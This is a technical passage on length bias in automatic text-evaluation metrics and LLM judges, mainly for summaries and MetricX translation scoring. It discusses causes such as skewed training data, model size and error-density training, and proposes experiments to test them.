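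The other test started from an empty text and added the original summary one sentence at a time. This is the closest equivalent to nested passages, but here the score should rise because the summary becomes more complete. Most of Llama's scores tended to rise, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6, while Prometheus's scores had no clear trend.

ROUGE fell as the summaries became more complete, with correlations of about −0.63. Cachola and colleagues think that ROUGE gives higher scores to short text that overlaps with the reference. That explanation seems doubtful because each added sentence came from the reference and should increase the overlap. The scores may instead have fallen because the mix of documents changed. Short summaries are complete after a sentence or two, so if they then drop out, the later averages come only from long summaries that are still far from complete. As with nested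 passages, the tester should use the same documents at every length.

### Answers scored by the points they cover

For answers to questions, an evaluator can define in advance which additions should count. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Judge Like Human Examiners*, have a language model divide a reference answer into scoring points. Each point $i$ gets a weight $w_i$ of 3, 2 or 1, depending on its importance. The model then gives the answer a mark $m_i$ of 1 if it covers the point fully, 0.5 if it covers it partly, and 0 if it doesn't. The score is

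$$S = \frac{\sum_i m_i w_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

Suppose a question has three points, weighted 3, 2 and 1. An answer that fully covers only the most important point scores 3/6, or 0.50. Adding a sentence that covers the point weighted 2 raises the score to 5/6, or 0.83. Adding another correct sentence that covers none of the points leaves it at 0.83. In a length test of this evaluator, the score should therefore rise when a new sentence covers a point and stay the same when it doesn't.

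This makes the effect of length predictable, but the score doesn't reward concision. A separate penalty applies when the answer contradicts a scoring point. Other irrelevant sentences don't lower the score, so an answer three times as long as necessary could get full marks.

Yu and colleagues also tested for length bias by grouping summaries of hotel reviews by length and comparing each method's scores with GPT-4o's rankings. In groups where length had little to do with the rankings, their method agreed with the rankings more closely than the alternatives did. This is indirect evidence, because they didn't lengthen the same answer while keeping its content fixed. GPT-4o also did the scoring, so the scores and rankings may share some biases.

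Other researchers avoid the problem by comparing only answers of similar length. *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (Hu, Song and colleagues, 2025) does this with AdapAlpaca, which matches the tested model's answers with reference answers in the same length range. This makes comparisons between models fairer, but it can't show how a judge treats a long answer compared with a short one.

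A tester could bring the joined-passage test closer to its original form by lengthening the source too. For summaries, the tester would join several short articles and join their verified summaries in the same order. For answers, the tester would do the same with several questions and their verified answers. Each added piece of text would then have a matching piece of source, so completeness and relevance should stay about the same. One weakness of this proposed design is that a reader might expect a summary of three articles to connect them or to leave out the least important one, so the articles should be about equally important and the prompt should ask for a separate summary of each.

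## Is skewed training data the reason scores fall?

Zhang and colleagues blame the falling scores on the human ratings that developers use to train metrics. They argue that long error-free translations are scarce in those ratings, so a metric learns to treat length as a sign of errors. They reject the alternative explanation that the models are too small to distinguish length from quality.

The analysis covers only MetricX-24. A skew in the ratings may explain why that metric's scores fell, but it can't easily explain why the scores of the three prompted judges fell too, because nobody trained those models specifically to reproduce these ratings.

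### Fewer perfect scores in longer blocks

Zhang and colleagues built blocks of up to 500, 1,000 and 2,000 tokens from WMT translations with MQM ratings. As the blocks got longer, fewer of them had a perfect human score. MetricX-24 QE also gave fewer perfect scores to longer blocks.

MetricX-24 was trained on much shorter texts than these test blocks. Juraska and colleagues took its MQM ratings from the 2021 and 2022 datasets. According to Deutsch and colleagues, the median translated sentence has 41 tokens in the 2021 data and 27 in the 2022 data, and three quarters of the sentences have at most 57 and 43 tokens, respectively. Training also cut off every segment at 512 tokens. MetricX-24 therefore learned from very little long text, with or without errors. It may have learned a link between length and errors from sentences, since a 50-token sentence has more room for errors than a 10-token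 one. But we can't tell this from the scores of 1,000-token blocks, because no training segment was that long.

It is also unclear whether the scarcity of error-free long texts is a flaw in the data. If one segment in ten contains an error and errors are independent, only 35% of ten-segment texts and 12% of twenty-segment texts are error-free. A representative sample of machine translations would then contain few error-free long texts, and a metric that predicts errors in long texts would usually be right, as the calibration argument implies. The data are skewed only for particular uses, such as filtering professional translations, where error-free long texts are much more common.

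Annotators may give perfect scores less often than they should. Almaghout and colleagues compared separate rounds of MQM annotation on the same segments from the 2023 WMT competition. The rounds agreed on which segments had no errors with an F1 score of only 0.10, where 1 is perfect agreement. The low score is partly expected, because chance agreement is low when few segments are error-free. Almaghout and colleagues think the likely causes are the length of the segments and disagreement over minor errors. If an annotator wrongly marked a minor error in one clean sentence out of ten, a clean ten-sentence text would get a perfect score only about a third of the time, and a metric trained on such ratings would learn to repeat the false errors.

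The remedy depends on why annotators mark more errors in long translations. If they are marking false errors, developers need better labels. If long translations really contain more errors, the labels are correct, and adding many long error-free texts would make the training data less like ordinary machine translation.

### Do larger models show less bias?

If a small model confuses length with quality because it lacks the capacity to learn anything subtler, a larger model trained on the same data should show less bias. Zhang and colleagues tested this with the three public sizes of MetricX-24, the largest of which has 13 billion parameters. The table shows how often each model rated the shorter of two paraphrases as better.

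| Model | Translations into other languages | Translations into English |
|---|---|---|
| Large | 51.6% | 49.6% |
| XL | 53.8% | 50.5% |
| XXL | 54.7% | 51.1% |

The preference doesn't shrink as models get larger. It may not grow either, because the largest increase is 3.1 points and the standard error is about 1.7 points per direction. For translations into English, all three models are so close to 50% that a larger model has hardly any bias to remove.

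Zhang and colleagues add that each model has substantial preferences in individual languages, and that these change with model size. But each language has only about 88 pairs in each direction on average, which gives a standard error of about 5 points, so some of these shifts are probably chance.

A more serious limitation is that the comparison used matched paraphrase pairs instead of joined passages. Qwen3-8B's contrasting results showed that one test can't replace the other. Running the nested passages through the same three models would test directly whether the fall in scores depends on size.

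Even if the fall were the same at every model size, skewed training data wouldn't be the only possible cause, because the three models also share an architecture, a training method, and a scale on which no penalty can be below zero. And if Zhang and colleagues used the versions trained with the examples Google later added to counter length bias, the size comparison measured models that had already been trained to reduce the problem.

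### Training on error density

The most direct evidence comes from changing what MetricX learns to predict. Zhang and colleagues divided each human penalty $R$ by the length $l$ of the segment and trained a MetricX QE model to predict the resulting error density:

$$D = \frac{R}{l}$$

When the model scores a new text, a program multiplies its predicted density $\hat{D}$ by the length to get a total penalty again:

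$$\hat{R} = \hat{D} \times l$$

On nested passages, this reduced the effect of length beyond three segments. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the training distribution causes the bias. According to an early version of the study, their chart of the result plots the absolute size of the change, so it shows that scores moved less but not whether they still fell.

Using density does not automatically produce the improvement. If the model predicts the same small false density for clean text of any length, multiplying that density by the length gives a penalty that grows in proportion to the length. The table shows this for 30-token segments, starting from a false density of 0.01 on a single segment.

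| How the false density changes | Score, 1 segment | Score, 3 segments | Score, 5 segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays the same | 98.8 | 96.4 | 94.0 |
| Falls with the square root of length | 98.8 | 97.9 | 97.3 |
| Falls in proportion to length | 98.8 | 98.8 | 98.8 |

If the false density stays constant, the score falls by 4.8 points, exactly as the additive baseline predicts. The middle row shows the expected result if the false density came from independent misjudgments that partly cancel out. Scores stay level only if the false density on five segments is a fifth of that on one. A model trained on density can therefore still have a length bias, and a smaller bias means that its density estimates for clean text fell faster as the text grew.

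### What density training changes

Density training doesn't correct the shortage of long error-free examples that Zhang and colleagues identify. An error-free text has a penalty of zero, which is still zero after dividing by length, so the number of these examples doesn't change. Only the targets for flawed texts change. A long text with scattered errors no longer has a much larger target than a short one, because the two now have similar targets. If density training works, scores more likely fall because of the use of total penalties, which grow with length, than because of the shortage.

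Zhang and colleagues report that the distributions of human scores for different block lengths nearly coincide when expressed as densities. The finding that perfect scores become rarer is compatible with this result if the curves don't separate perfect texts, the only ones with zero density, from nearly perfect ones. For example, one minor error in a 2,000-token block gives a density of 0.0005, which looks like zero on most charts.

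Density training also changes how much each example counts. Juraska and colleagues trained MetricX-24 to minimise the squared difference between its prediction and the human score. If the density version kept this rule, its error on a text is

$$\left(\hat{D} - \frac{R}{l}\right)^2 = \frac{(\hat{R} - R)^2}{l^2}$$

This is the ordinary squared error on the total penalty, divided by the square of the length, so a text twice as long counts a quarter as much. The method therefore gives long examples less influence, although it is meant to make up for having too few of them.

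With unlimited data and a model flexible enough to fit it, this weighting would not change the scores. The model would learn the correct average penalty for every kind of text, and since the text itself reveals its length, dividing and multiplying by the length would cancel out. The two versions gave different scores, so at least one of them must have learned the data imperfectly. Part of the original fall may therefore come from poor generalisation to long text, rather than from a pattern that MetricX learned correctly from its training data. This weakens the argument that model size rules out underfitting.

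### Ranking before and after

To check whether reducing length bias had made the metric worse at finding errors, Zhang and colleagues compared the two versions on standard tests of agreement with human ratings. Soft pairwise accuracy measures how well a metric ranks translation systems, taking into account how clear each difference is. Acc-23 measures how well it ranks individual translations.

| Test texts | System ranking, original | System ranking, density | Acc-23, original | Acc-23, density |
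|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 86.89 | 87.76 | 58.81 | 58.87 |
| Blocks of up to 500 tokens | 87.22 | 87.66 | 66.38 | 65.45 |
| Blocks of up to 1,000 tokens | 86.62 | 86.57 | 71.55 | 70.67 |
| Blocks of up to 2,000 tokens | 85.86 | 84.70 | 74.53 | 73.09 |

No score drops by more than 1.5 points, so density training does little harm. But the system ranking results get steadily worse relative to the original as texts get longer, from a gain of 0.87 points on sentences to a loss of 1.16 on the longest blocks. Acc-23 also drops most on the longest blocks. This is what one would expect if training gave long texts less weight, although differences this small could also be noise.

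These tests mostly compare translations of the same text, so a score shift that depends on length largely cancels out. They show that density training preserved most of the metric's ability to rank translations, but they don't show that its scores became more accurate across lengths.

### Testing the cause directly

Training data can affect how an evaluator reacts to length, since GPT-4o's error counts varied less after Domhan and Zhu fine-tuned it on texts of mixed lengths. Developers could test whether a shortage of long clean examples causes the fall in scores by adding such examples to a metric's training data and repeating the joined-passage test. As of December 2026, no published study appears to have done both.

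Some researchers have trained metrics on joined text without testing for length invariance. Deutsch and colleagues trained one version on randomly chosen passages, most of them short, and another on equal numbers of passages of each length from one to ten sentences. The second version did not agree better with human ratings. Haq, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *Long-context Reference-based MT Quality Estimation*, joined human-rated sentences and gave each joined text a weighted average of their scores. Their metrics correlated better with human ratings than metrics trained only on short segments. Neither result shows whether this training makes error-free passages lose fewer points, because a metric can rank long translations well while scoring all of them too low.

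A direct experiment would need several versions of the same metric, identical except for the extra training data:

| Extra training data | What it would show |
|---|---|
| None | The original fall |
| Verified segments, used singly | The effect of more clean text |
| The same segments, joined into passages | The effect of long clean text |
| Ordinary rated segments, joined, with their penalties added up | The effect of long text in general |

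If the shortage of long clean examples is the cause, training on the joined verified passages should reduce the fall in scores much more than training on the same segments singly. If joined ordinary segments work just as well, MetricX's training data probably contained too little long text of any quality. The training passages must come from different documents than the test passages. Developers should also train each version several times, since results can vary between runs.

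The amount of added data matters too. In the second stage of training, Juraska and colleagues added only about one reference translation with a target penalty of zero for every 5,000 ordinary examples. With this and other artificial data, one reference-based version scored the reference as the better translation in 83% of cases, up from 77%. Those examples came from ordinary WMT segments and were not chosen for their length, so they are weak evidence about long passages. Training with several proportions of long clean text could show whether the fall in scores shrinks steadily as the proportion grows.

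Training on too many clean passages could make the metric rate all long text highly, so developers would have to check that it still gives damaged passages lower scores. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* also argues that training on segment-level ratings is unlikely to make a metric good at judging documents. Training on joined segments might therefore stop the fall in scores but not help the metric detect errors between sentences.

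Longer texts that people have rated as a whole would be better training material. The new WMT task on error-free segments could supply some, because a multi-sentence segment counts as error-free only if human annotators mark no errors in it and score it at least 85. The organisers expect an uneven split between error-free and flawed segments, and they provided no training data specific to the task. Annotators agree little about which segments are error-free, so a second person should check each segment before it becomes a training example.

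MetricX-25 allows a test that needs no new training. *MetricX-25 and GemSpanEval* explains that the model's input includes a label that determines whether it predicts an MQM penalty or an overall rating. A tester could run the same nested passages with each label. If total penalties cause the fall, scores should fall less when the model predicts an overall rating. They might still fall somewhat, as they did for CometKiwi, which was trained only on overall ratings.
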